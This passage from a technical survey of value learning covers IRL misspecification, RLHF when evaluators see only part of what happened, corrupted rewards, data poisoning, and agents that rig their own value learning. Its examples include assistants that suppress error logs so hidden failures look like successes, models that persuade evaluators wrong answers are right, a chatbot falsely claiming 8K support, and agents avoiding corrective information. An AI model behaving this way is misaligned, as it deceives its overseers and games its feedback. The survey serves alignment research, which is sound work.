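More data can correct a wrong parameter in a model of the right form, but it can't correct a model that leaves out what drives people's judgements. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people compare courses of events by adding up the rewards within each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider this assumption flawed. In one of their examples, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip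 contains a penalty, so the sum of rewards favours the first, but most people would probably prefer the second. A learner that assumes people compare sums might then wrongly assign a positive reward to scraping the wall.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. They prove that unlimited comparisons made this way identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If people instead judge a clip by its summed reward, the learner can fail to find such a reward function, for example when each clip lasts only one step. In a grid world, regret predicted people's actual preferences better than summed reward did and led to better policies.

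However, regret depends on how well things could have gone from each state, which the learner has to calculate from its world model. So although regret accounts for preferences better, using it gives errors in the world model another way to affect the learned values.

Models of behaviour can go wrong in a similar way and still predict well. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, it might predict fewer than 99. A learner trained only to predict actions would then learn the wrong values, and more data of the same kind would make it more confident in them.

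In another example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. One IRL model assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. Its estimate of how much she valued the paper got worse with each day she waited, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she did write it, the estimate rose only to about where it had started, because the model now attributed everything she had done to noise. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

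### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about a person still lead to a usable reward function when the learner has unlimited data. They counted a learned reward function as usable if it had the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

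| The learner assumes that the person | Errors tolerated for the same best policies | Errors tolerated for the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | The ranking may be wrong even without any error |
| Follows softmax choice | Any, if she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Balances reward against keeping her actions varied | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

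The second row shows that the softmax model still works if the mother doesn't follow its exact formula, as long as she makes the best choice more often than any other. But all of these results assume that the learner knows how actions change the state and how strongly the mother discounts the future. None of the three models is robust to an error in either. Skalse and Abate added that if the learner were nearly right about both, the learned reward function would presumably be nearly right too.

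Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in the world model's transition probabilities, however small, can put the learned reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would be. That distance is about 0.5 on their scale, which runs from 0 for two reward functions that rank policies the same way to 1 for two that rank them in the opposite order.

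The photo example shows how. Suppose 6% of copies are damaged and the mother knows it, but the assistant thinks the figure is 5%. Deleting the originals without a check is worth 0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 100 = −5.06 to her. Suppose her behaviour reveals this value exactly. If x is the reward for deleting when the copy is intact and y the reward when it is damaged, the assistant will accept any pair for which

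0.95x + 0.05y = −5.06.

If the assistant already knows that x is 1, it will conclude that y is about −120, a moderate error given the true value of −100. But if x can be anything, the pair x = −80.36 and y = +1,425.64 fits equally well, which makes losing the photos a huge gain. With this reward function, the assistant still leaves the originals alone at a 5% risk. At the true risk of 6%, however, deletion is worth +10, so an assistant that later corrected its world model would start deleting photos. If it had used 6% from the beginning, deletion would have been worth −5.06 under every pair that fitted her behaviour.

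The discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose a task has two steps, and the learner adds 950 points to the reward for the first and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for the second. With a discount factor of 0.95, the changes cancel. With 0.94, they make the task worth 10 points more. Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary considerably, so a learner will rarely know the right figure.

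A slightly wrong estimate of what the person does can also be enough to reverse the learned preference. With β at 1, someone who likes one album 0.01 points better than another picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. Telling the two people apart takes about 40,000 choices. Skalse and Abate show that requiring reward functions to be large doesn't solve this, because a reward function can be large while the part that affects behaviour is small. Their measure doesn't account for how strongly a person cares, though. Confusing these two people counts as a complete reversal, even though either of them would lose only 0.01 points by getting the wrong album.

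These results do not contradict Zolnouri and Cayci, whose bound shrinks as the world model improves. Zolnouri and Cayci limit the size of the weights, which can exclude a reward of +1,426 from the start, and they hardly count errors that the comparisons provide little information about. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and ask for a guarantee that holds in the worst case. They note that restricting the set of reward functions might restore some guarantees, as fixing x at 1 did in the example. The designer would then have to be sure that the set still contains the true reward function.

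Outside the worst case, a partial improvement can still be worthwhile. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes experiments with models of behaviour from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The paper also describes an attempt to learn the model of behaviour from data, which had significant practical difficulties.

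In the photo example, the assistant could correct its estimate of the share of backups that are damaged by opening some of them. It would have to open about 2,000 to tell a 6% rate from a 5% rate with reasonable confidence. Watching the mother for longer would not correct the estimate, because her choices show only what deletion is worth to her overall.

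## What is learned when people judge outcomes they can only partly see?

In the example of the two weekends, the assistant misjudged the light and the mother judged it correctly. When an assistant does the work itself, she is more likely to be the one who is mistaken. The assistant has a record of which commands it ran and how they ended, while she sees only what appears on her screen.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. RLHF follows the two-stage plan described earlier, with a reward model learned from preference comparisons. Lang and colleagues assume that the system observes the whole state, so the errors they study come only from what the person can't see.

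Suppose the assistant backs up the family's new photos every night, and the mother looks at its log in the morning. A successful backup is worth 10 points to her and a failed one 0. A full log shows her whether the backup succeeded, but reading it takes time she values at 2 points. An empty log leaves her 70% confident that the backup succeeded, whether or not it did.

### What standard learning maximises

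The return of a trajectory τ, written G(τ), is the total reward over all its steps. After seeing observations o, the person gives each trajectory a probability B(τ | o), and she judges o by the return she expects:

V(o) = Σ_τ B(τ | o) × G(τ).

For the empty log, V is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

| What happened | True worth | Her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Success, empty log | 10 | 7 |
| Failure, empty log | 0 | 7 |
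| Success, full log | 8 | 8 |
| Failure, full log | −2 | −2 |

When she compares two mornings, she chooses by softmax on these judgements, so her log-odds of preferring o to o′ are β × (V(o) − V(o′)).

The evaluator's belief can be any probability distribution, whether or not she reached it by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues assume that she computes expected returns over whole trajectories, which real people don't do. They regard this assumption as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

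The standard method leaves out her belief. It assumes she judged the trajectories themselves and looks for a return function Ĝ that would explain her choices on that assumption.

Dividing the log odds of her choices by β gives V(o) − V(o′), which the method treats as Ĝ(τ) − Ĝ(τ′). With τ′ fixed, Ĝ(τ) equals V(o) plus a constant, where o is what she sees when τ happens. Lang and colleagues call this function G_obs. For example, the mother judges an empty log one point below a logged success, so the learner assigns every night with an empty log a value one point below that of a night with a logged success, even if the backup failed.

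Training then selects the policy π with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs(π), when it should maximise the average true return, J(π). The derivation assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that a given trajectory always produces the same observations. If observations are random, its last step fails because the log odds of an average differ from the average of the log odds.

J_obs and J would be equal if she knew exactly which policy the assistant followed and reasoned perfectly from that. For example, her 70% estimate is accurate if 70% of the assistant's empty logs follow a success. But training changes the assistant's policy, and in the model she has no way of noticing the change.

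### Hidden failures and unneeded proof

Suppose the family has a working drive, on which every backup succeeds. If the assistant leaves the log empty, the outcome is worth 10, but she judges it at 7. If it writes a full log, the outcome is worth 8, and she judges it at 8. Training selects the full log because she rates it higher, so she spends 2 points' worth of time every morning checking backups that always succeed.

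On a second, faulty drive, the ordinary backup always fails, and the assistant can suppress the error message so the log stays empty. It can also run a repair program, which always writes a full log and completes the backup 80% of the time. The repair is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6, and she judges it at 6 on average. The hidden failure is worth 0, but she judges it at 7, so training selects it over the repair.

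Lang and colleagues define both problems by how far off the person's judgement is. A trajectory's overestimation error is G_obs − G if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its underestimation error is defined the same way, using G − G_obs. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation errors over the trajectories that the policy π produces.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if both its E⁺ and its J_obs are higher, meaning that the person overrates it more and also rates it higher overall. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if both its E⁻ and its J are lower, meaning that the person underrates it less but it is worth less to her. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week and needs only fifteen minutes to report last week's work. If the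 student spends the whole hour reporting, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

Being more suspicious in general would not help the mother. If c is her confidence after an empty log, she rates that log 10c. Training produces unneeded full logs on the working drive if c is below 0.8, and hidden failures on the faulty drive if c is above 0.6. Every value of c leads to at least one of these problems, and 0.7 leads to both. To avoid both, she would have to know which drive was in use and what an empty log means on each.

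### The theorem

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Suppose each trajectory always produces the same observations, and RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects a policy that is not truly optimal. If the truly optimal policy π* does not also maximise J_obs, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from a single trajectory. At most one of its two errors is above zero, so the overestimation error minus the underestimation error always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

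E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Writing this for π and for π*, subtracting and rearranging gives

[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, because the person judges π to be better but π* is actually better. So at least one bracket on the left is positive. If the first is positive, π has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, which is overjustification.

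If the assistant uses each drive half the time, the averages are as follows:

| | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly best policy (empty log on the working drive, repair on the faulty one) | 8 | 6.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Learned policy (full log on the working drive, hidden failure on the faulty one) | 4 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The left side of the equation is 3.5 + 1.5 and the right side is 1 + 4. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favour by at least as much as the true value falls. Here the error shifts by 5 points and the true value falls by 4.

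The theorem compares two policies, so finding that people overrate a system doesn't show that training produced the wrong policy, since even an optimal policy can look better than it is. A policy can also be a poor choice even if it looks worse than it is. This can happen when the best action looks just like a disastrous one and training results in a mediocre action instead.

Sometimes no answers a person could give would lead to the right policy. Suppose the assistant can copy the photos at full size or in a compressed form, and the mother can't tell the two kinds of copy apart. She would prefer full size, but full-size copying occasionally stops with a visible error. Whatever she answers, the learner must give both kinds of copy the same score. If that score is higher than the score for a visible error, training favours compressed copying because it never produces one. If it is lower, training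 favours producing the error. Lang and colleagues use an example like this to argue that a different model of how people choose would not always fix RLHF.

### How suspicious a person has to be

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install a second package. The drivers alone are worth 1, and both packages together are worth 11. If the second installation fails, the total is −4, or −4 − r if the assistant also suppressed the error message, where r is how much the person minds the suppression. She sees a log that mentions only the drivers. With probability p she suspects a hidden failure, and otherwise she assumes the assistant never tried.

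She judges this log at 1 − p × (5 + r) and a visible failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore pays whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 0.83, so even a person who is 80% sure that an unmentioned package means a hidden failure will train the assistant to hide failures, because openly admitting a failure makes the person certain of it.

If the second package has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Standard RLHF never selects that policy if the installation has any chance of working, because stopping always produces the suspicious log, while trying and hiding any failure produces it only when the attempt fails. If the person is suspicious enough, RLHF instead selects an assistant that tries openly, even though trying is a loss on average, because she rates a visible failure above the suspicious log.

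Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on the choices of a simulated person. In the drivers example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In a second example, about an assistant that could write needlessly long logs, the results deviated from the prediction in four settings.

### Evidence from human evaluators

Problems of this kind appeared in practice before anyone had a theory of them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using judgements from people who watched videos of it. The evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and so rewarded the wrong movement (Lang and Forré, 2025, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*).

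In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that language models trained with RLHF had learned to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers to questions and programming tasks were right. The evaluators had too little time or expertise to check the work properly, and they overestimated how well the models had done. Limited time or expertise can have the same effect as an empty log, because the person's belief after looking is what matters in the theory.

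Later work has found the same gap between approval and results in other settings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. The customers rated each conversation as soon as it ended. During training, their satisfaction rose steadily while the value of what they bought fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

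People's feedback also depends on what they believe a system will do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller choosing between a short, risky path and a longer one. The short path is better if the trained system will follow it perfectly. If the labeller chooses it on that assumption and the system later makes mistakes along the way, preferring the longer path would have produced a better policy. A study with human participants confirmed that people's beliefs about a system's abilities affect the preferences they give.

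### What stays ambiguous when the beliefs are known

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it leaves out the person's belief. If the learner knows that belief, B(τ | o), exactly and uses it to interpret her choices, it can work out V for every observation up to a constant, given unlimited comparisons. But many return functions may give the same V.

For the empty log, the learner knows only that

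0.7x + 0.3y = 7,

where x is the return from a silent success and y the return from a hidden failure. The true values, 10 and 0, satisfy this equation. So do 4 and 14, which would make hiding failures the best thing the assistant could do. More comparisons wouldn't help, because she would give the same answers under both.

Lang and colleagues describe exactly which return functions remain. Ĝ fits all the feedback if and only if

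Ĝ = G + G′ + constant,

where G′ meets two conditions. Its expected value under the person's belief must be zero for every observation she could receive, so that adding it changes none of her judgements. It must also be a sum of rewards attached to individual states, because the true return has that form. They call the set of functions G′ that meet both conditions the ambiguity. If only the zero function meets both, the ambiguity vanishes and the feedback determines the return function up to a constant.

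The second condition can remove a lot. Suppose the learner may assume that a success is worth the same with either kind of log, apart from a fixed cost k for reading a full one, and that the same holds for a failure. The mother judges a logged success 10 points above a logged failure, so x − y = 10. She judges a logged success 1 point above an empty log, so

(x − k) − (0.7x + 0.3y) = 0.3 × (x − y) − k = 3 − k = 1,

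which gives k = 2. The feedback now determines everything except the zero point, although she never finds out what happened on nights with an empty log. But if she also minds having a failure hidden from her, a hidden failure has a value of its own that no full log can reveal. Her comparisons then no longer determine both that value and k.

In the drivers example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages beforehand. The person's feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. A reward function that fits this feedback could assign a very high value to success with error messages turned off and a low enough value to ordinary success to keep the average the same. A system trained on it would turn the messages off every time. This is more serious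 than the ambiguity described earlier, in which additions to the reward cancel over time, because it can change the best policy even if the world stays the same.

If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned return. Suppose the learner thinks the mother is 75% confident after an empty log, when she is actually 70% confident. It still finds that x − y = 10, but it calculates k as 1.5 instead of 2. If ambiguity remains, this guarantee does not hold. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit all the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the person's belief.

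### A proof of concept

In four small simulated cases, Lang and colleagues compared standard learning with a version that used the person's beliefs. Two cases came from the drivers example, and two came from an example in which a successful second installation leaves no message unless the assistant asks for a long log, which the person would rather not see.

| Case | Standard learning | Learning with known beliefs |
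|---|---|---|
| Drivers, 50% chance of success, person 50% suspicious | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| Drivers, 10% chance of success, person 90% suspicious | Tries openly | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| Long log, person 90% confident in silence | Skips the second installation | Installs quietly (best) |
| Long log, person 10% confident in silence | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly (best) |

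Standard learning never found the best policy, but learning with known beliefs found it in three of the four cases. Both drivers cases still had some ambiguity in theory, and the researchers attributed the success in the second one to luck. The tests were also much easier than real use, because there were only eight possible trajectories, the simulated person followed the assumed formula, and the learner received her exact choice probabilities and beliefs.

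Outside a simulation, nobody can write down a person's probability for every possible course of events, and different people have different beliefs. Lang and colleagues mention ways to deal with this, such as combining many judgements that are easy to collect and based on partial views with a few that are harder to collect and based on full views. Another is to let evaluators question the system about what happened, which requires getting it to report the information it has.

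### Modelling beliefs without knowing them exactly

Lang and Forré start from the point that people think about features of what happened, such as whether the backup is complete, and not about whole sequences of states. A trajectory τ has each feature to some degree λ_k(τ). After seeing o, the person believes that the feature is present to degree ε_k(o). If R_k is how much she values feature k, then

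G(τ) = Σ_k λ_k(τ) × R_k and V(o) = Σ_k ε_k(o) × R_k.

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs lets the learner attribute her feedback to what she thought she saw. If she approves because she believes the robot hand has grasped the ball, the learner counts her approval in favour of grasping, even if the hand was only hovering in front of the ball. The model also covers people who can see everything but can't assess it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof they can't follow.

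For the backups, take two features, "backup complete" and "full log to read". The mother believes these are present to degrees 0.7 and 0 when the log is empty, 1 and 1 when it records a success, and 0 and 1 when it records a failure. If the features have values of 10 and −2, her judgements are 7, 8 and −2, as before. The learner can work out both values from any two of these judgements, but if she saw only empty logs, the value of the second feature would remain unknown. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no ambiguity remains in the return function. One sufficient condition is that every feature combination that can really occur is a weighted sum of the combinations she believes in.

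The learner won't know her exact features either, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model can stand in for the true one. They say that a model covers the true one if it can represent every return function the true one allows, together with the resulting feedback. If the covering model is also complete, the learner can use it instead and still infer the correct return function. For example, if a mother cares only whether a backup exists somewhere, a model with separate features for a complete backup on each of two drives could cover her beliefs, because the learner can give both features the same value. Adding features makes it easier to cover her beliefs, but the learner then needs more varied feedback before the model is complete.

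Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, which may already contain most of the concepts people use, but they report no experiments. Li, Liu and colleagues object that earlier belief-based methods need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. They train a second model to look for deception in the full record of what the system did. A covering model might avoid the need to specify beliefs by hand, but nobody has yet shown that one can be built for open-ended tasks.

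### Judging after the consequences

Another approach is to wait for the outcome before asking for a judgement. If the mother rated each backup only after trying to open the photos, she would give the hidden failure 0 and the silent success 10. Waiting is often impractical, and it may be unethical to let people suffer from bad advice so that a system can learn. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences. A world model predicts what the person would do after the conversation and how it would turn out, and the evaluator sees this predicted outcome before giving feedback.

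With immediate feedback, the evaluator must predict the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by what it says. In hindsight simulation, a world model predicts how a given purchase would turn out, and the developer can leave the conversation out of the model's input. The predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't make them more favorable by exaggerating, so training gives it no incentive to do so.

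In the simulated shop, the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score. Training with simulated hindsight raised this score above zero and narrowed the gap between satisfaction and true value. When no television had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained this way said so. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

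A language model played the customers and judged the conversations used for training, so the training experiments show how the method works with simulated evaluators. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained with hindsight feedback.

The simulation still has to reflect the facts. Suppose a world model for the backups has no information about the faulty drive and predicts that any backup succeeds 70% of the time. The assistant gains nothing from a reassuring log, because the log doesn't affect the prediction. But a hidden failure still gets an average judgement of 7, just as it did from the mother. Hindsight also helps only if somebody would notice the outcome. A damaged backup may cause no trouble for ten years, so it would be judged favourably in a simulation that covers only the next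 month.

### When the person's own state is hidden

The mother may rate the same log differently when she is tired or annoyed. Lang and colleagues leave such changes out, but they are central to *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's model, the person has an internal state that the learner never observes, such as her mood or her confidence that a text is making progress. This state can depend on everything that has happened so far, and it affects both her satisfaction and her feedback.

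A learner could deal with this by treating every possible history as a separate state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Kausik and colleagues give algorithms whose guarantees avoid that exponential growth if the possible reward models are simple enough. They also allow feedback along the way, which can help greatly. In one of their examples, an agent opens a combination lock by listening for a click after each correct digit. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but if every click is audible, the agent can open it in at most 60 attempts by trying the digits one at a time.

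They also show that a simple way of converting a method for individual ratings into one for comparisons always fails in their setting, and they provide a different conversion that keeps the guarantees.

However, their algorithms maximise the person's satisfaction, including whatever her internal state contributes to it. If the mother's internal state is false confidence that the photos are safe, the satisfaction it gives her counts as reward. The algorithms could learn accurately how an empty log reassures her and then produce more empty logs. To prevent this, the designer would have to separate the parts of her internal state that change what she values from the parts that are beliefs about the world, and feedback alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

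## What if someone gains by changing what is observed?

If an assistant recommends backup drives to millions of families, the makers of those drives have a reason to falsify the data it uses. One maker could post thousands of fake reports that its drives restored albums without a fault. Hoang describes poisoning attacks, in which outsiders bias the data the system learns from, and evasion attacks, in which they submit only cases that the finished system gets wrong. High average accuracy doesn't protect against evasion, because the attacker chooses the cases.

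### Robust estimation

Suppose eleven thermometers measure the temperature of a room full of drives. Ten read 20 °C, and somebody has tampered with the eleventh so that it reads 1,000 °C. The mean is 1,200/11, or about 109 °C. The median, the middle reading when they are sorted, is 20 °C. By controlling one thermometer, the attacker can set the mean to any value but can't change the median.

Honest readings usually differ a little, and attackers can use that spread to shift the median. If six honest thermometers read between 18 and 22 °C and the five that attackers control all read 1,000 °C, the median is 22 °C, the highest honest reading. The median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as honest thermometers are the majority. Once six of the eleven collude, they can set it to any value. Another formula wouldn't help, because the honest readings would now look like the faulty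 minority.

When a system estimates thousands of quantities at once, small shifts in each median can add up to a large error. Hoang cites newer algorithms that limit this error, but they also need an honest majority to give a single reliable answer. Hoang would run many copies of each component in his scheme and combine their outputs robustly, so that a few hacked copies do little harm. But an honest majority can be hard to keep because, as he points out, malicious newcomers might behave well until there are enough of them to take over.

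Sources can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three apps report that the backup copy is intact, and each is as reliable as the light on the cheaper drive, so each report triples the odds. Starting from a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, three independent reports would raise the odds to 108 to 1, a probability of 0.991, which is just enough to justify deleting the originals. If all three apps read the same light, the odds are only 12 to 1, a probability of 0.923. Taking the median of the three reports would not reveal the problem, because they agree.

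The assistant can include tampering in its observation model. Suppose the copy's condition doesn't change, and there is a 5% chance that somebody has rigged the light to stay green regardless of that condition. Green lights then raise the assistant's belief that the copy is good from 0.8 to at most 0.979, after five in a row. Further green lights lower it, to 0.93 after twenty in total, because a light that hadn't been rigged would probably have shown red by mistake by then. The light alone never makes the assistant confident enough to delete anything.

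### What a signature establishes

A drive can use a secret key to compute a digital signature for every message it sends, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. A valid signature shows that whoever produced the message had the secret key and that nobody has changed the message since. Hoang expects signatures to help separate reliable data from deepfakes, and expects distributed storage to preserve a traceable record.

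A signature doesn't establish that a message is true. A drive with a broken sensor can produce a valid signature for "copy intact", and so can a thief who has the key. Someone could also resend last month's message, unless it contains a date or counter that the assistant checks. If someone withholds a message, the assistant has no signature to check, so the data can still be missing not at random.

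A thousand signatures don't prove that there are a thousand households, because one company could create all the keys. To prevent this, someone must verify who holds each key, which means collecting personal information. Hoang considers balancing useful data against privacy a major challenge.

### Corrupted rewards

A system can itself gain from false data if its reward depends on them. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put such cases into a common model. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

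R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s describes how state s distorts the reward. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. The agent in this model always knows the state, but doesn't know which rewards are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would if it knew the true reward function. They prove that if every reward function and every form of corruption are possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

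The proof pairs each explanation of the data with an opposite one. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking. Both figures may be accurate, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.8, with a corruption that turns every reward x into 1 − x. Both explanations will always predict the same observations. For each activity, the true rewards under the two explanations add up to 1, so any behaviour that does well under one does badly under the other.

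The theorem therefore depends on treating the mirror-image explanation as possible. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since it allows observed rewards to be unrelated to true ones, and they conclude that designers should state how the two are related.

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check the sensor in the shower against. The paper proves that even an agent that pursues true reward, and treats observed reward only as evidence, can do almost as badly as possible. If it can't tell which states are corrupt, it may stay in one permanently.

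Evidence from elsewhere can correct this. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, the second option requires reports from five states, so that three correct reports outnumber two false ones. This is the same majority condition as for the median. The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, and that correct reports agree. If everyone the robot asks has the same misconception, more reports won't help.

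Everitt and colleagues think stories and careful human evaluations could meet these conditions, because a story can describe any state, and people can evaluate a state while the agent is back in the laboratory. Watching a person act is less reliable, because her actions mainly give information about states she could soon reach. In one of their examples, all the evidence comes from a single state, where the robot always sees the person act as if she preferred that state. She may prefer it, or the robot may be misperceiving her actions there. If the robot considers misperception less likely, it stays in that state forever, even if she wanted the other state.

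When richer evidence is unavailable, one proposal is for the agent to choose at random among all states with a high observed reward. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward tends to choose corrupt states, whereas a random choice usually avoids them. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret per step is at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for agents that maximise observed reward. This guarantee requires that high true rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

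### Steering what there is to learn

A value learner with perfect sensors can still influence which evidence it receives. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's proposal, illustrates how this can start, using the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. If the drone judges a delivery by its present, evenly divided values, both destinations score the same, so it has no reason to find out where the customer is. To have a reason, it must judge a future delivery by the values it will have at that time. But then it may also prefer futures in which its values are easy to satisfy.

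*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a deliberately absurd example. An agent considers it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks its programmers which is right, they will say "cake". If it asks, it bakes one cake and scores 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths, which score 3 with probability 0.5, or 1.5 on average, so it chooses not to ask.

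The mistake is that the agent knows what it would learn and still doesn't believe it. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs can't behave this way, because the average of a person's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals her present probability. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about values. For every utility function U and action a,

E[P(U is right) after a] = P(U is right) now.

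An assistant can violate this condition if it predicts answers with one model and interprets them with another. Suppose it thinks the mother is equally likely to treasure her photos or be indifferent to them, and it can ask, "You don't need these old pictures, do you?" She will certainly say no if she is indifferent, and will say no out of politeness with probability 0.9 if she treasures them. If the assistant uses a reward model in which any "no" proves indifference, it can expect the question to raise the probability of indifference from 0.5 to 0.95. Since deleting photos is worth more if she is indifferent, the assistant has a reason to ask the leading question. With a single, consistent model, a "no" raises the probability only to 0.526 and a "yes" lowers it to 0. The expected probability is still 0.5, so the assistant gains nothing by asking a leading question.

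Armstrong shows that the condition is still not sufficient. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects to make three of the easier one, for an average score of 1.5. If somebody is going to tell it that the harder option is right, it will make one of those and score only 1, so it avoids being told. Yet the probability that cakes are right is 0.5 on average whether or not it is told. Being told changes the connection between the value and which option is easier.

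The equation therefore has to hold given any fact, as well as on average. The agent then can't gain by avoiding or seeking information about its values, except by making better decisions. Armstrong grants that it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a safer design in terms of what the learner learns about. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

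| What the child believes about the parents | Can the child steer the answer? |
|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | No, asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes, by choosing whom to ask |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Not on average, but the choice of parent still matters when they disagree |

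They call the first process uninfluenceable and the second riggable. The third is unriggable, because no action changes the average, but it is still influenceable. A chess example shows why an influenceable process can be dangerous even when it is unriggable. A coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

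An uninfluenceable learner treats the right reward function as a fact about the world that its own actions don't determine. For the photo assistant, that fact might be how much the mother valued her photos on the day she installed it. Her later answers are evidence of this, though her answers to leading questions are weak evidence. Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, based on what the learner would have learned if it had behaved differently. A similar proposal in the forum post is to model future feedback without the agent's influence on it. The post's test is whether the agent would gain by pressing a button that rewrites human brains. In both approaches, someone has to choose the reference day or default behaviour, and a fixed day ignores any later change of mind the mother reaches on her own.

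In his 2015 paper, Armstrong also offers a way to make the agent indifferent to a change of values. When its utility function switches from u to v, compensating constants cancel the expected gain or loss, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. But before the switch, it will sacrifice anything it will value later for the slightest gain by its current values. For example, an assistant about to learn that photos matter could delete them all first.

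### Hiding information to help

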